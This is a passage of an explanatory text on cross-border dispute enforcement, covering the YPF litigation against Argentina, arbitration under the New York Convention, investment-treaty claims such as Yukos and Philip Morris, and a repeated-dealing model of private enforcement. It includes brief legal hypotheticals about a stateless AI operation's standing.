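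Foreign states are generally immune from lawsuits in American courts, except over commercial activity. In 2018 a federal appeals court let the case go ahead because the claim concerned a promise to investors, not the seizure of Repsol's shares. Judge Loretta Preska of the federal district court in New York ruled for the investors in 2023 and awarded them $16.1 billion, including interest, or about 45% of Argentina's national budget for 2024.

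Winning the case did not get the investors their money. A foreign state that loses a case still keeps immunity for much of its property, including most property it does not use for business. In 2025 Preska ordered Argentina to transfer its YPF shares to New York and hand them to the investors as part payment. Argentina appealed, and another court paused the dispute over the order while it considered the main case.

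In *Petersen Energía Inversora v. Argentine Republic* (2026), the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit then reversed the investors' award on 27 March by two votes to one. Argentine law governed the claim because YPF was an Argentine company and its bylaws chose that law. The majority held that the bylaws did not give one shareholder a right to damages from another for breach of contract, and that Argentina's expropriation law ruled out the claim in any case. The reversal also ended the order to hand over the shares, so the appeals court never decided whether such an order was lawful.

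The YPF case is therefore only partly about uncollectible debts. From 2023 to 2026 the investors' main difficulty was s, the share they could collect, but in the end they lost the case, so the failure was in p, their chance of winning. Letters Blogatory's *Case of the day* (2026), a blog post by an American lawyer, argues that the New York courts did not fail and gave both sides a fair hearing, and that the investors had bought into an Argentine company and could not expect the protections of Delaware law.

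The price of Petersen's claim gives a sense of the risk. A subsidiary of Burford Capital, a company that finances lawsuits, paid €15 million for the right to 70% of whatever Petersen recovered. After the 2023 judgment, that share was worth about $10 billion on paper, more than 500 times what Burford had paid. The price is only a rough measure of the odds, because Petersen was selling in bankruptcy, the size of any award was unknown, and Burford had to pay for years of litigation. But a claim that someone expected to win and collect easily would have sold for far more.

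In June the full appeals court refused to rehear the case, and in early October Burford asked the US Supreme Court to review it. Preska then formally cancelled her judgment and closed the case. MercoPress' *Argentina awaits the Supreme Court after the YPF case is closed* (2026) notes that the Supreme Court usually accepts only about 80 of the 7,000 to 8,000 petitions it receives each term. Argentina filed its opposition on 2 December. The investors have also begun arbitration against Argentina at the World Bank's centre for investment disputes.

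Argentina is resisting another debt, which courts have upheld for much longer. La Prensa's *YPF* (2026) reports that American courts have ordered Argentina to pay $390 million for expropriating the airline Aerolíneas Argentinas, based on an arbitral award from 2017. This year they allowed the creditor, an investment fund called Titan Consortium, to seek the seizure of Argentine assets. Argentina still refuses to pay and plans to ask the Supreme Court to review the case.

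## Arbitration and its dependence on courts

Companies that distrust each other's courts can hire private arbitrators to decide their disputes. The arbitrators can meet anywhere, apply the law named in the contract and issue a binding award without a judge, so arbitration can look like a legal system that doesn't need a state.

To test that, suppose the server contract is still governed by New York law but requires disputes to go to three arbitrators under the arbitration rules of the Paris-based International Chamber of Commerce (ICC). The arbitration is seated in London, so English courts supervise it and can set the award aside. The buyer has again failed to pay the $50 million.

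### From the clause to the award

The arbitrators' power comes from the arbitration clause in the contract. If the buyer ignores the clause and sues in Virginia, the arbitrators cannot stop a Virginia judge from hearing the case. The supplier has to ask the judge to send the companies to arbitration. Under the New York Convention, a 1958 treaty on arbitration, the judge must agree unless the clause is void, no longer in effect or impossible to carry out.

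Each company then names an arbitrator, and those two choose the third. If the buyer refuses to name anyone, the ICC can appoint someone instead. The ICC made 27% of the appointments in its cases in 2025. It also rules on objections to arbitrators, and accepted two of the 38 it received that year. If the clause had named no institution, the supplier might have needed an English judge to appoint the missing arbitrator.

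The seat is a legal choice, so an arbitration seated in England remains legally English even if the hearing takes place in Seoul or by video. Companies usually agree on the seat, and the ICC picked it in only 10% of cases in 2025. The most common seats were in France, the United Kingdom and the United States.

If the supplier worries during the case that the buyer is moving its money, an ICC emergency arbitrator can issue an order within 15 days, before the main arbitrators are in place. Such orders are rare. Companies applied for 30 in 2025, and only 10 of the 25 resulting decisions granted any part of the request. An arbitrator's order also binds only the companies that agreed to arbitrate. The supplier needs a court to freeze an account at a bank that never signed the contract, or to force an unwilling outsider to testify.

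If the arbitrators award the $50 million, the buyer may just pay. According to a guide for judges from ICCA, an international body of arbitration specialists, losing parties comply with most awards, but the guide gives no figures. In a 2008 survey by Queen Mary University of London and the accounting firm PwC, 84% of the company lawyers who answered said that the losing side had paid voluntarily in more than three-quarters of their cases. The lawyers were reporting their own experience. The losers also knew that a court could make them pay, so the survey does not show how many would have paid without that threat.

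### Collecting under the New York Convention

If the buyer refuses to pay, the arbitrators cannot seize anything. The supplier has to take the award to a court wherever the buyer has assets.

The convention makes a foreign award much easier to enforce than a foreign court judgment. A member state's courts must treat the award as binding and enforce it through local procedures, and they can't impose much heavier conditions or much higher fees than they do for domestic awards. UNCITRAL (2026), the United Nations commission on trade law, lists 172 parties to the convention, including the United States, South Korea, China and Ireland. North Korea, Somalia and Yemen are among the few countries outside it. The Hague convention on court judgments has far fewer members.

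To be paid from the buyer's cash in Dublin, the supplier would give an Irish court the award and the arbitration agreement. Once the court approved the award, the supplier could use the same collection methods as any other creditor in Ireland.

If the supplier could collect 80% of an arbitration award instead of 40% of a court judgment, the value of its claim would rise from $16 million to $34 million, assuming the odds and costs used earlier.

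Arbitration's advantage lasts only as long as judges enforce the awards. ICCA points out that a foreign company usually brings its award to the loser's home country, because the assets are there, so to enforce it a judge must rule for a foreign company against a local one. If some courts favour their own nationals, others may do the same in return.

### How often companies choose arbitration

Queen Mary University of London's regular survey usually finds that about 90% of respondents prefer arbitration for cross-border disputes, and the figure was 87% in 2025. Many of them want to combine it with mediation or other ways of settling.

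Nyarko (2018), in *We'll See You in . . . Court!*, collected 507,852 contracts that companies had filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission between 2000 and 2016, and trained a program to find the clauses on disputes. Only 25% of the international contracts had an arbitration clause, 34% named a court, and at least 41% had neither.

Much of the gap probably comes from who was in each sample. ICC describes the 2025 survey as covering arbitration professionals and users, and Nyarko suspects that the people most interested in arbitration are the most likely to answer a long questionnaire about it. His contracts, like the 157 supply contracts discussed earlier, came from companies with strong American ties and had to be important enough to file. The few of his contracts with no American party were the most likely to provide for arbitration. Readers can therefore learn little from his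 results about a sale between a Korean and a German company, or from the surveys about what a typical American company puts in its contracts.

Even studies of American filings disagree on how common arbitration clauses are in international contracts. Nyarko cites one that found them in 20% of 272 contracts and another that found them in 61% of 136. The second used a commercial database whose search methods may have favoured certain kinds of contract.

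Nyarko found that the share of contracts with an arbitration clause ranged from 7% when the foreign company came from the Virgin Islands to 60% when it came from Ghana. Arbitration clauses outnumbered court clauses only when the foreign company's country scored in roughly the bottom 13% for the quality of its legal institutions. Nyarko concludes that companies treat arbitration as a second-best substitute for good courts.

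A company with an award against a Ghanaian business may still need a Ghanaian court to collect. But the convention gives a local judge fewer reasons to refuse an award than a foreign judgment, and the company can also take the award to court in any other member country where the business has assets. Nyarko measured the general quality of legal institutions, not how often courts enforced awards, so his evidence for this explanation is indirect.

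Courts also have the advantage of publishing their decisions, whereas arbitral awards usually stay private. Arbitrators also charge for their time. Nyarko puts the average bill from the arbitrators and the institution in a $20 million ICC dispute at about $450,000, excluding lawyers' fees. For smaller disputes, such as one over the $600,000 order of spare parts, the ICC has a cheaper procedure in which a single arbitrator is supposed to decide within six months.

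Companies filed 881 cases under the ICC's arbitration rules in 2025, and a record 1,869 were pending at the end of the year. The median new case was worth $5 million, and in 31% of new cases all the parties came from the same country. The London Court of International Arbitration is smaller, with a little over 300 new arbitrations in 2024. These figures show steady demand, but because they count disputes, they don't measure what share of contracts provide for arbitration.

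### When a court can refuse an award

If the arbitrators misread "six months after delivery", an Irish judge could not reject the supplier's award for that reason. Article V of the convention, reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *1958 Convention on the Recognition and Enforcement of Foreign Arbitral Awards* (2019), lists only seven grounds for refusal. The buyer must prove any of the first five it relies on, while the judge can raise the last two even if the buyer does not.

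| Ground for refusal | How it might arise in the server dispute |
|---|---|
| A party lacked legal capacity, or the arbitration agreement was invalid | The contract names a buyer that no state had ever incorporated |
| The losing party had no proper notice or no chance to present its case | The supplier sent every notice to an office that it knew was empty |
| The award goes beyond what the parties agreed to arbitrate | The arbitrators also rule on an unrelated patent licence |
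| The tribunal or its procedure broke the parties' agreement | One arbitrator decides a case that required three |
| The award is not yet binding, or a court at the seat has suspended it or set it aside | An English judge finds that the supplier bribed an arbitrator |
| Local law does not allow arbitration of the subject | The award decides how to rank creditors in the buyer's bankruptcy |
| Enforcement would violate the country's public policy | The supplier won the contract by bribing an official |

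Courts in different countries apply these grounds differently. Nyombi and Siliafis, in *Rationalizing the Defences to Enforcement under the New York Convention 1958*, describe the gap as significant and argue for a narrower, more uniform approach.

Courts in different countries can reach opposite conclusions about the same award, as they did in a dispute over housing for Pakistani pilgrims in Mecca. In 1996 a Saudi company, Dallah, signed a contract with a trust that Pakistan's government had created by temporary decree. The decree lapsed a few months later, and the trust ceased to exist. Dallah brought an arbitration against the government in Paris and won about $20 million. In 2010 the UK Supreme Court, applying French law, refused to enforce the award because the government had never agreed to arbitrate. A few months later, a Paris court applied the same law and upheld the award. Norton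 Rose Fulbright's *Issues relating to challenging and enforcing arbitration awards* explains that English law lets a losing party object that it never agreed to arbitrate even if it did not first challenge the award at the seat of the arbitration, while some other countries do not allow this.

Dallah could at least pursue the government behind the trust. Suppose instead that an AI operation beyond state control sold the buyer $5 million of computing services and won an award for the price. The buyer could argue that the convention does not apply, because it covers disputes between "persons, whether physical or legal", and the operation is neither. The operation's lack of nationality would not itself be a problem. *Court Decisions*, a commentary on the convention, explains that whether the convention applies does not depend on the parties' nationality.

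The buyer could also argue that the operation lacked the capacity to make an arbitration agreement. Under Article V, the parties' capacity depends on "the law applicable to them", but the article gives no rule for identifying that law. For a company, courts commonly look to the place of incorporation or the head office. An operation with no charter or office would struggle to name any law that gave it capacity. It could avoid the problem by having a front, such as a recognised company, sign the contract, but the front would then own the award and the legal right to the $5 million.

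Courts can also refuse to enforce an award on public policy grounds, though they usually read this exception narrowly. In 1974 a federal appeals court in New York enforced an award in favour of an Egyptian company against an American contractor that had abandoned a paper mill during the 1967 Arab-Israeli war. The contractor argued that staying would have gone against American policy because the United States had fallen out with Egypt. The court held that it could refuse enforcement on this ground only if enforcing the award would violate the country's "most basic notions of morality and justice".

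ICCA's guide gives a somewhat wider description that includes rules serving a state's essential political, social or economic interests. A judge might decide that paying an operation that no government could hold to account would violate such rules, and could refuse enforcement on that ground even if the buyer never raised it.

### How an English court cancelled an $11 billion award

Process & Industrial Developments (P&ID), a small company from the British Virgin Islands, signed a 20-year gas contract with Nigeria in 2010. Nigeria was to supply gas, and P&ID was to build a plant to process it. Neither did so, and P&ID began arbitration in 2012.

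The three arbitrators ruled in 2015 that Nigeria had broken the contract. Nigeria persuaded a court in Lagos to intervene, but the arbitrators decided that the arbitration's legal seat was England and continued. In January 2017 two of the three awarded P&ID $6.6 billion for lost profits, plus interest at 7% a year. The total eventually exceeded $11 billion and was growing by more than $1 million a day.

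In 2019 an English judge ruled that P&ID could enforce the award like a court judgment. Nigeria then asked the High Court in London to set the award aside. The 28-day deadline had passed years earlier, but a judge allowed the late challenge because Nigeria had strong evidence of fraud. Nigeria had obtained some of that evidence by asking American courts to order banks to hand over records.

After a trial in 2023, Mr Justice Robin Knowles found that P&ID had obtained its awards by fraud. It had bribed a lawyer at Nigeria's petroleum ministry when the contract was made and kept paying her during the arbitration to keep the bribes secret. It had given the arbitrators false evidence about how the contract came about. It had also obtained Nigeria's confidential legal documents and used them to follow its opponent's strategy. Knowles set the awards aside that December.

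The arbitrators had missed all of this. They had worked in private, and Nigeria's lawyers had not given them the evidence that came out later. The English court could hold a public trial with far more evidence. Its decision also gave Nigeria a defence under Article V in every other member country. If no court had supervised the arbitration, Nigeria might have had to prove the fraud separately in each country where P&ID found assets to seize.

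### Arbitration detached from any country's law

Some arbitration lawyers think the seat's courts should have much less power. Jan Paulsson, one of the best-known advocates of this view, argued in the early 1980s that an international award need not depend on the law of the place where the arbitrators made it. Companies often choose a seat because it is neutral or convenient, and may not want its judges to have the final word. A court at the seat may also favour its own government. On this view, the courts asked to seize assets can check the award, so a separate check at the seat is unnecessary.

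The convention leaves room for courts to enforce an award that the seat's courts have set aside. Under Article V, a court "may" refuse to enforce such an award, and Article VII lets the winner rely on any more generous local law. French courts have been the most willing to enforce these awards. In 1994 France's highest civil court upheld recognition of an award made in Geneva that a Swiss court had set aside, and in 2007 it declared that an international award is not anchored in any national legal order. American courts are usually less willing. According to *Recent Developments*, a page of news about the convention, a federal court in Washington held in 2016 that an award "does not exist to be enforced" once a court has lawfully set it aside.

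The lawyer F. A. Mann rejected the idea of detached arbitration in 1967, arguing that companies can give arbitrators binding power only because some state's law allows it. The French cases do not really refute his argument, because French law required the judges to recognise those awards.

An award with no seat would be even harder to enforce. According to Linklaters' *Table of parties to the Convention*, 82 countries applied the convention in 2023 only to awards made in another member's territory. The United States and South Korea are among them, according to *Contracting States*, a list of the convention's members and their reservations. If the supplier's arbitrators declared that they had made their award in no country, the buyer could argue in Virginia that the convention did not cover it.

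The winner of an arbitration can sometimes enforce the award in another country even after a court at the seat has annulled it. A Mexican subsidiary of the American engineering company KBR won an award of roughly $300 million against Pemex, Mexico's state oil company, over two offshore gas platforms. A Mexican court annulled the award in 2011, relying partly on a law passed after the companies had signed their contract. But a federal appeals court in New York upheld enforcement in 2016, finding that the annulment violated basic notions of justice. Pemex, which did business and had assets in the United States, agreed the next year to pay $435 million.

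## Investment treaties: claims by companies against foreign states

KBR's subsidiary could pursue Pemex because their contract had an arbitration clause, but a government that takes a company's property may never have signed a contract with the company. Suppose the Delaware company opens a $500 million data centre abroad, and the host country's parliament then passes a law giving the building and servers to a state-owned firm without compensation. The company can sue in the country's courts, but the judges may have to apply the new law, and they may owe their jobs to the government that proposed it.

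A company has more bargaining power with a foreign government before it builds there. Brada, Drabek and Iwasaki (2021), in *Does Investor Protection Increase Foreign Direct Investment?*, explain that a government may offer generous terms to attract a project and regret them once the company has built assets it cannot move. The government can then raise taxes, restrict the business or seize it. A company that expects this may not build. *World Investment Report 2026*, from UNCTAD, the United Nations trade and development body, attributes much of the growth in foreign investment in 2025 to a few very large projects, particularly AI infrastructure.

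An investment treaty is an agreement between states that lets investors from one state bring claims against another before arbitrators. A company can bring a claim without a contract with the host government, but it must have a link to another state that signed the treaty.

### When only a home state could complain

Companies needed a home state even before these treaties existed. Under diplomatic protection, a state takes up its national's claim against another state through protests, negotiations or a case in an international court. In a dispute over Barcelona Traction, a Canadian company whose subsidiaries supplied electricity in Spain, the International Court of Justice (1970) set out who can get this help.

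A Spanish court declared the company bankrupt in 1948, and its Spanish business passed to a rival group. Belgium argued that Spain had acted unlawfully and that Belgians owned 88% of the shares. It put the company's net value at $88.6 million, which made the Belgian share about $78 million.

The court rejected the claim by fifteen votes to one without deciding whether Spain had broken the law. It relied on the same separation between a company and its owners that stops a shareholder's mortgage lender from seizing the company's servers. A wrong done to the company may therefore harm its shareholders' interests without infringing their rights. Belgium could have claimed if Spain had interfered with the shareholders' own rights, such as the right to vote or to receive declared dividends, but Belgium did not argue that it had. Otherwise only the company's home state could claim, and that was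 Canada, where the company was incorporated and had its registered office.

Canada had protested to Spain for several years and then stopped, for reasons it never fully revealed. The court held that Canada's decision to stop did not entitle Belgium to step in. A state is the "sole judge" of whether to protect its nationals, and it may decide on political grounds unrelated to the case. The court said that shareholders who wanted more protection needed a treaty or a special agreement with the host government.

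### From a claim to an award

At least 2,661 investment treaties, including trade agreements with provisions on investment, were in force at the end of 2025, according to UNCTAD. In a typical treaty, each state agrees in advance to arbitrate with investors from the other state. The data-centre owner accepts that offer by filing a claim, usually after giving notice and trying to negotiate for several months.

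The arbitrators first check that the claimant is an investor of the other state. For an individual, this usually depends on citizenship. The Energy Charter Treaty, a 1994 agreement on energy investments, has a typical definition for companies, which covers any company "organized in accordance with the law applicable in that Contracting Party". Under that wording, a certificate of incorporation is enough. Some treaties also require a head office or real business in the home state, and some let the host state deny protection to shell companies.

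The claimant must also have an investment. The treaty between Hong Kong and Australia, for example, covers "every kind of asset, owned or controlled by investors of one Contracting Party", provided the host state admitted the asset under its own laws. A data centre would easily qualify, but the Korean manufacturer's $50 million sale of servers probably would not, because many tribunals look for a lasting commitment of money that is exposed to the risks of a business.

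Most treaties forbid a state from expropriating an investment unless it acts for a public purpose, does not discriminate and pays compensation. They also commonly promise treatment no worse than local companies receive, and "fair and equitable treatment", which a state can breach by subjecting the investor to a grossly unfair trial or breaking a promise the investor relied on. A seizure can breach the treaty even if the host country's courts approved it under local law.

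Three arbitrators usually hear the case, and the parties choose them much as they would in a commercial arbitration. The arbitrators rarely order a state to return property. If they value the data centre at $500 million, the government can keep it but owes the company that sum plus interest.

Many cases go to the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), part of the World Bank. Under the ICSID Convention, a member state's courts must treat an award of money as if it were a final judgment of their own. Unlike under the New York Convention, which covers most other treaty awards, they cannot refuse enforcement on public policy grounds. Only a committee within ICSID can annul the award. Neither convention removes the immunity that protects much of a state's property from seizure.

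### Arranging a nationality

A company can often choose its nationality for treaty claims. If the United States has no treaty with the country that took the data centre, the Delaware company cannot bring a treaty claim in its own name. Its Irish subsidiary probably could not either, because Ireland has almost no bilateral investment treaties. The Netherlands has many, and if a Dutch holding company had owned the data centre, it could claim under one of them even though its money and instructions came from the United States.

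The oil company Mobil reorganised its Venezuelan investments under a Dutch company to gain access to ICSID arbitration. Venezuela objected, but the arbitrators called such access "a perfectly legitimate goal" for future disputes.

The tobacco company Philip Morris tried something similar in Australia. On 29 April 2010, the Australian government announced that it would require plain packaging for cigarettes. A Swiss company then owned the group's Australian business, and Australia had no investment treaty with Switzerland. That September the group decided to transfer the business to Philip Morris Asia, a Hong Kong company, and completed the transfer in February 2011. Parliament passed the packaging law on 21 November 2011. According to IISD's *Corporate restructuring and abuse of rights*, Philip Morris Asia began arbitration under Australia's investment treaty with Hong Kong the same day.

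In the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Award on Jurisdiction and Admissibility* (2015), the three arbitrators dismissed the case without deciding whether plain packaging broke the treaty. The Hong Kong company had bought the business before the law passed, so it met the treaty's basic requirement on timing. But the arbitrators held that a company abuses its rights if it restructures to gain a treaty's protection when there is already a "reasonable prospect" of the dispute. Philip Morris argued that nobody could have been confident that the law would pass, especially after an election left Australia with a minority government. The arbitrators answered that the government had never withdrawn the plan. They also found that the main, and perhaps only, reason for the transfer was to bring a treaty claim.

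The data-centre owner would therefore be safest setting up its Dutch company before building. If it waited until ministers had announced the seizure, it would probably lose its claim.

An AI operation beyond state control could not make such an arrangement in its own name, because no state would have incorporated it or granted it citizenship. Typical treaty definitions of an investor would exclude it, and no government could present its claim as a national's. The operation would again need a front, such as a Dutch company, which would own any compensation.

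### How often investors win

UNCTAD counted 1,463 known treaty cases by the end of 2025, including 56 that investors started that year. Almost 80% of the new cases were against developing countries, and about a third concerned mining or the extraction of oil, gas or coal. UNCTAD's *Recent trends in investor–State arbitration cases* (2025) reports that investors sought at least $100 million in about 60% of cases and more than $1 billion in 143 cases.

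States have won 38% of the cases that have ended. Investors have won money in 29%, and in another 3% the arbitrators found a breach but awarded nothing. The parties settled 17%, and 13% stopped for other reasons. Investors won money in about 41% of the cases that arbitrators decided. Their overall success rate is harder to judge because most settlements are confidential and some include payments.

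ICSID's total was 1,118 cases by 30 June 2026, according to HSF Kramer's *ICSID caseload statistics 2026* (2026). ICSID registered 60 cases in the preceding twelve months, down from 67 the year before. Many of the cases in its total also appear in UNCTAD's count, but ICSID's total includes claims based on contracts and national laws.

### Whether treaties raise foreign investment

If treaties make governments' promises more credible, companies should invest more in countries that sign them. Economists have tested this many times, with conflicting results. Brada and colleagues combined 2,107 estimates from 74 studies and found an average effect "so small as to be considered zero". They also found signs that studies reporting a positive effect were more likely to be published.

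Bellak's *Economic Impact of Investment Agreements* (2015) reached a similar conclusion from 40 studies. In the raw averages, a treaty appeared to raise investment by 4% to 13%, depending on how the studies measured it. After Bellak corrected for publication bias, the effect on annual investment flows fell to 2.3%, which he considered negligible.

Brada and colleagues caution that current methods may fail to detect a real effect. The data are poor, partly because companies route money through other countries to gain treaty protection. If the Delaware company invests through the Netherlands, statistics may show a Dutch investment, and a researcher could credit the wrong treaty or miss the effect.

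The effect on investment can also differ between treaties, which an average does not show. Desbordes, in *A Granular Approach to the Effects of Bilateral Investment Treaties*, finds a large positive effect for treaties that let investors bring arbitration claims against states. Lee and Johnston find that treaties attract more investment when the partner country is rich and influential, and suggest that investors expect it to put pressure on the host government. If so, a home state's political power matters even when companies can bring claims themselves.

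India provides a more direct test because it ended dozens of treaties within a few years. Kotyrlo and Kalachyhin (2023), in *The effects of India's bilateral investment treaties termination on foreign direct investment*, found that investment from the affected countries fell significantly. This is some of the best evidence that treaties matter, but total investment in India may have fallen by less, because an investor that lost one treaty could have sent its money through a country whose treaty was still in force.

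Mobil and Philip Morris clearly valued treaty protection. But a holding company is cheap compared with an oil project, so restructuring to get that protection does not show that they would have refused to invest without it. The evidence best supports a small average effect of treaties on investment, though the effect may be larger for some treaties and investors.

### Collecting from a state that refuses to pay

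The largest treaty awards came from the break-up of Yukos, once Russia's biggest oil company. The government dismantled it in the 2000s through huge tax bills and forced sales. Its main shareholders were holding companies in Cyprus and the Isle of Man. Russia objected that Russians controlled them, but the arbitrators held that, under the Energy Charter Treaty, only the place where a company was organised mattered. In 2014 they ordered Russia to pay about $50 billion.

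Russia had signed the treaty but never ratified it, and a Dutch court set the awards aside for that reason in 2016. An appeals court restored them in 2020, and Russia's last challenge in the Netherlands failed in 2025. London's High Court then allowed the shareholders to enforce the awards in England. By then Russia owed more than $65 billion, according to *Английский суд признал решение Гаагского арбитража по делу ЮКОСа* (2026), a report in the Russian business newspaper Коммерсантъ.

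More than twelve years after the awards, the shareholders are still trying to collect. Russia has appealed in England, where the Court of Appeal ordered it in October 2026 to provide nearly £1 million in security. Law360's *Russia Must Put Up Security In $50B Yukos Award Suit* reports that the court saw a "real risk" that Russia would not pay if it lost. A federal court in Washington has considered pausing its case until a higher court rules on the same issue in another lawsuit, according to Law360's *Pause Mulled In $50B Yukos, Russia Award Case*.

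The news agency ПРАЙМ reports that two of the shareholders have also asked Belgian courts for access to Russian assets at Euroclear, a Brussels company that holds securities for banks and governments (*Экс-акционеры ЮКОСа требуют российские активы в Euroclear*, 2026). Euroclear holds most of the Russian central bank money that the European Union froze in 2022. Central banks usually have strong immunity from creditors, and sanctions block transfers of the money, so the shareholders face a difficult case.

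Other creditors are competing for what Russia owns abroad. Коммерсантъ's *Yle сообщила о попытках взыскать с РФ и «Газпрома» в Финляндии* (2026) describes three claims in Finland that total more than €25 billion. The largest, for €16.4 billion, is against the export arm of the state gas company Gazprom for cutting off deliveries in 2022. Ukraine's state energy company, Naftogaz, is seeking €4.9 billion from Russia under a 2023 award for assets it lost in Crimea. Finnish authorities have frozen just over €35 million of Russian property, mostly real estate, for Naftogaz and its subsidiaries.

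Naftogaz can therefore collect about 0.7% of its claim in Finland. This share is s in the formula for the value of a lawsuit. Because the claim is so large, even that may cover the lawyers' bills. Naftogaz is also trying to collect in the United States. Law360's *Russia Can't Duck $5B Ukraine Energy Co. Award Suit* reports that a federal judge in Washington has rejected Russia's argument that there was no agreement to arbitrate, so the enforcement case there can continue.

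Western companies that lost businesses in Russia after its 2022 invasion of Ukraine may struggle to collect for the same reason. In April 2023 Russia put the Russian power subsidiaries of Finland's Fortum and Germany's Uniper under state-appointed managers. That July it did the same to the Russian businesses of the food company Danone and the brewer Carlsberg, which both companies later sold to Russian buyers. Fortum began arbitration in 2024, seeking billions of euros under Russia's treaties with the Netherlands and Sweden, although Fortum is Finnish.

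Russian courts can make such claims risky. In 2025 a Moscow court ordered the German energy company Wintershall Dea to drop its treaty case against Russia and threatened it with a €7.5 billion penalty. Russia never ratified the ICSID Convention, so companies that win will generally have to enforce their awards under the New York Convention and compete with Naftogaz and the Yukos shareholders for Russian assets.

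Spain has far more property within foreign creditors' reach, but it has also resisted paying. It attracted investors in solar and wind power with generous subsidies, then cut them after the 2008 financial crisis. Foreign investors brought around 50 claims and won awards worth well over €1 billion, most of which Spain had not paid by 2025. The European Union's highest court ruled in 2021 that investors from one member state could not use the Energy Charter Treaty to arbitrate against another member state. In March 2025 the European Commission decided that paying one of the awards would be illegal state aid.

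Spain therefore has to break either EU law or its obligation to pay. The investors have gone to courts outside the EU. Australia's highest court in 2023, and appeals courts in London and Washington in 2024, let enforcement cases against Spain go ahead despite its claims of immunity. Those rulings helped the investors turn their awards into local judgments, but they still had to find Spanish property that immunity did not protect.

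### Limits on what governments can regulate

Critics of investment treaties worry more about claims over ordinary laws than about claims over seizures. Suppose the host country doesn't seize the data centre but limits its electricity use during a shortage, and the owner loses $100 million. Many treaties cover indirect expropriation, in which a state destroys an investment's value without taking it, and require fair treatment in vague terms. The owner could file a claim, and a small country might drop the limits rather than risk losing.

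Something like this happened with tobacco. New Zealand announced in 2013 that it would wait for the outcome of legal challenges to Australia's packaging law before bringing its own into force. It passed its law in 2016, after Australia had defeated Philip Morris Asia's claim.

Supporters of these treaties reply that arbitrators often reject claims against genuine regulation. Philip Morris also challenged Uruguay's health warnings and other packaging rules, but it lost in 2016 and had to pay most of Uruguay's legal costs. Even when an investor wins, the state can usually keep its law and pay compensation. But even a government that expects to win has to pay lawyers and faces uncertainty until the case ends. Australia needed four years to defeat a claim that the arbitrators found abusive.

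Countries can reduce the problem by writing more precise treaties. UNCTAD finds that 75% of the treaties with investor protections signed between 2021 and 2025 contain an exception for good-faith measures in the public interest. However, 85% of the treaties in force date from 2010 or earlier.

States had terminated at least 600 investment treaties by the end of 2025. India ended its treaties with more than 70 countries between 2016 and 2021 after several prominent claims against it, according to Clifford Chance's *India's foreign investment strategy* (2025). The United Kingdom and the European Union withdrew from the Energy Charter Treaty in 2025, but the treaty protects existing investments for 20 years after a member leaves.

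States are still signing new treaties, including 44 in 2025. India has resumed signing them, but its new ones are narrower. Under its treaty with the United Arab Emirates, signed in 2024, an investor generally has to pursue its claim in the host country's courts for three years before it can start arbitration. The law firm Freshfields reports that India's finance ministry confirmed in February 2026 that it was revising its model treaty.

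## Doing business without courts, and what it costs

The Yukos shareholders are struggling to collect their award, but many traders do business with no prospect of getting one. These traders rely on private enforcement, which means using reputation, deposits, exclusion, software or threats, instead of a court, to make people keep their promises.

Suppose a customer that no state recognises wants to buy the $50 million of servers. The Korean manufacturer could not sue if the customer failed to pay, so it would probably demand the full price in advance. The customer could not sue either, so after paying it would have to trust the manufacturer to deliver.

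### Why a prepaid seller might deliver

The servers cost $45 million to make. The manufacturer earns $5 million if it delivers them and $50 million if it keeps the money and sends nothing. A seller that cared only about money would cheat on a single deal, but it might deliver if the customer planned to order again and would never return after being cheated.

Let v be the seller's profit from each honest deal and g the extra gain from cheating once. The weight the seller puts on the next deal, δ (delta), reflects interest and the risk that the deal never happens. If the next order is a year away, the interest rate is 6% a year and there is a 10% chance of no further orders, δ is 0.9 ÷ 1.06, or about 0.85.

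A seller that always delivers expects profits worth v + δv + δ²v and so on, which add up to v/(1 − δ). A seller that cheats gets v + g now and nothing later. Honesty pays if v/(1 − δ) is at least v + g. Subtracting v from both sides leaves δv/(1 − δ) ≥ g, so the profit from future deals must be worth at least as much as the gain from cheating. Rearranging gives:

**δ ≥ g/(g + v)**

For the server order, g is $45 million and v is $5 million, so the threshold is 45/50, or 0.90. A manufacturer with a δ of 0.85 would take the money.

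The customer could improve its chances by ordering the same servers in ten smaller deliveries a year and paying for each one separately.

| | One order a year | Ten deliveries a year |
|---|---|---|
| Payment in advance | $50 million | $5 million |
| Extra gain from cheating (g) | $45 million | $4.5 million |
| Profit from an honest deal (v) | $5 million | $0.5 million |
| Threshold for δ | 0.90 | 0.90 |
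| Seller's actual δ | 0.85 | 0.984 |
| Value of future profits | $28.3 million | $30.5 million |
| Seller's better choice | Cheat | Deliver |

The threshold stays the same because g and v shrink by the same proportion. But the next deal is now about five weeks away instead of a year, so the seller gives it more weight. The seller can steal only a tenth as much at a time, while future business is worth about as much as before.

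This works only while the seller expects more business. If both sides know which delivery is the last, the seller has no reason to make it, and a customer that foresees this won't pay for it. A seller can also deliver several small orders to win a large prepayment, then disappear.

### Merchants who shared information about cheats

A seller that deals with each customer only once may still deliver if its next customer will hear about any cheating, but getting that information to the right people is difficult. *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) models a medieval solution in which a private judge, the "law merchant", keeps records but cannot seize anything.

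In the model, two traders who have never met each pay the judge to check whether the other has an unpaid judgment. If both records are clean, they trade. A trader who is cheated can complain, at some cost, and the judge can award damages. If the cheat refuses to pay, the refusal goes on his record and nobody will deal honestly with him again. Only traders who paid for a check can complain. This gives everyone a reason to look up the records, which the punishment depends on.

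The damages have to be high enough to cancel the gain from cheating and make a complaint worthwhile, but low enough that the cheat would rather pay than stop trading. If complaining costs little, the condition is the same as for repeated dealing, except that the cost of checking reduces the profit from each honest deal. If checks cost the server manufacturer $1 million per order, its threshold rises from 0.90 to 45/49, or about 0.92.

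Milgrom and colleagues based the model partly on the Champagne fairs, where merchants from Flanders, France and Italy traded cloth, spices and credit in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries. Their paper describes the merchants as having developed their own law without a state to enforce contracts. Edwards and Ogilvie (2011), in *What lessons for economic development can we draw from the Champagne fairs?*, argue that this account is wrong. The counts of Champagne ran four levels of courts and appointed fair-wardens, who by the 1260s could confiscate goods, impose fines and jail people. Towns and monasteries ran competing courts, which foreign merchants chose to use.

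The counts did use exclusion against people their officials could not reach. When men from Piacenza robbed Italian merchants on their way to the fairs in 1242–43, the count threatened to ban all Piacenzan merchants unless the victims received compensation. The model may therefore describe a real incentive, but the fairs are poor evidence that large-scale trade can function without a state.

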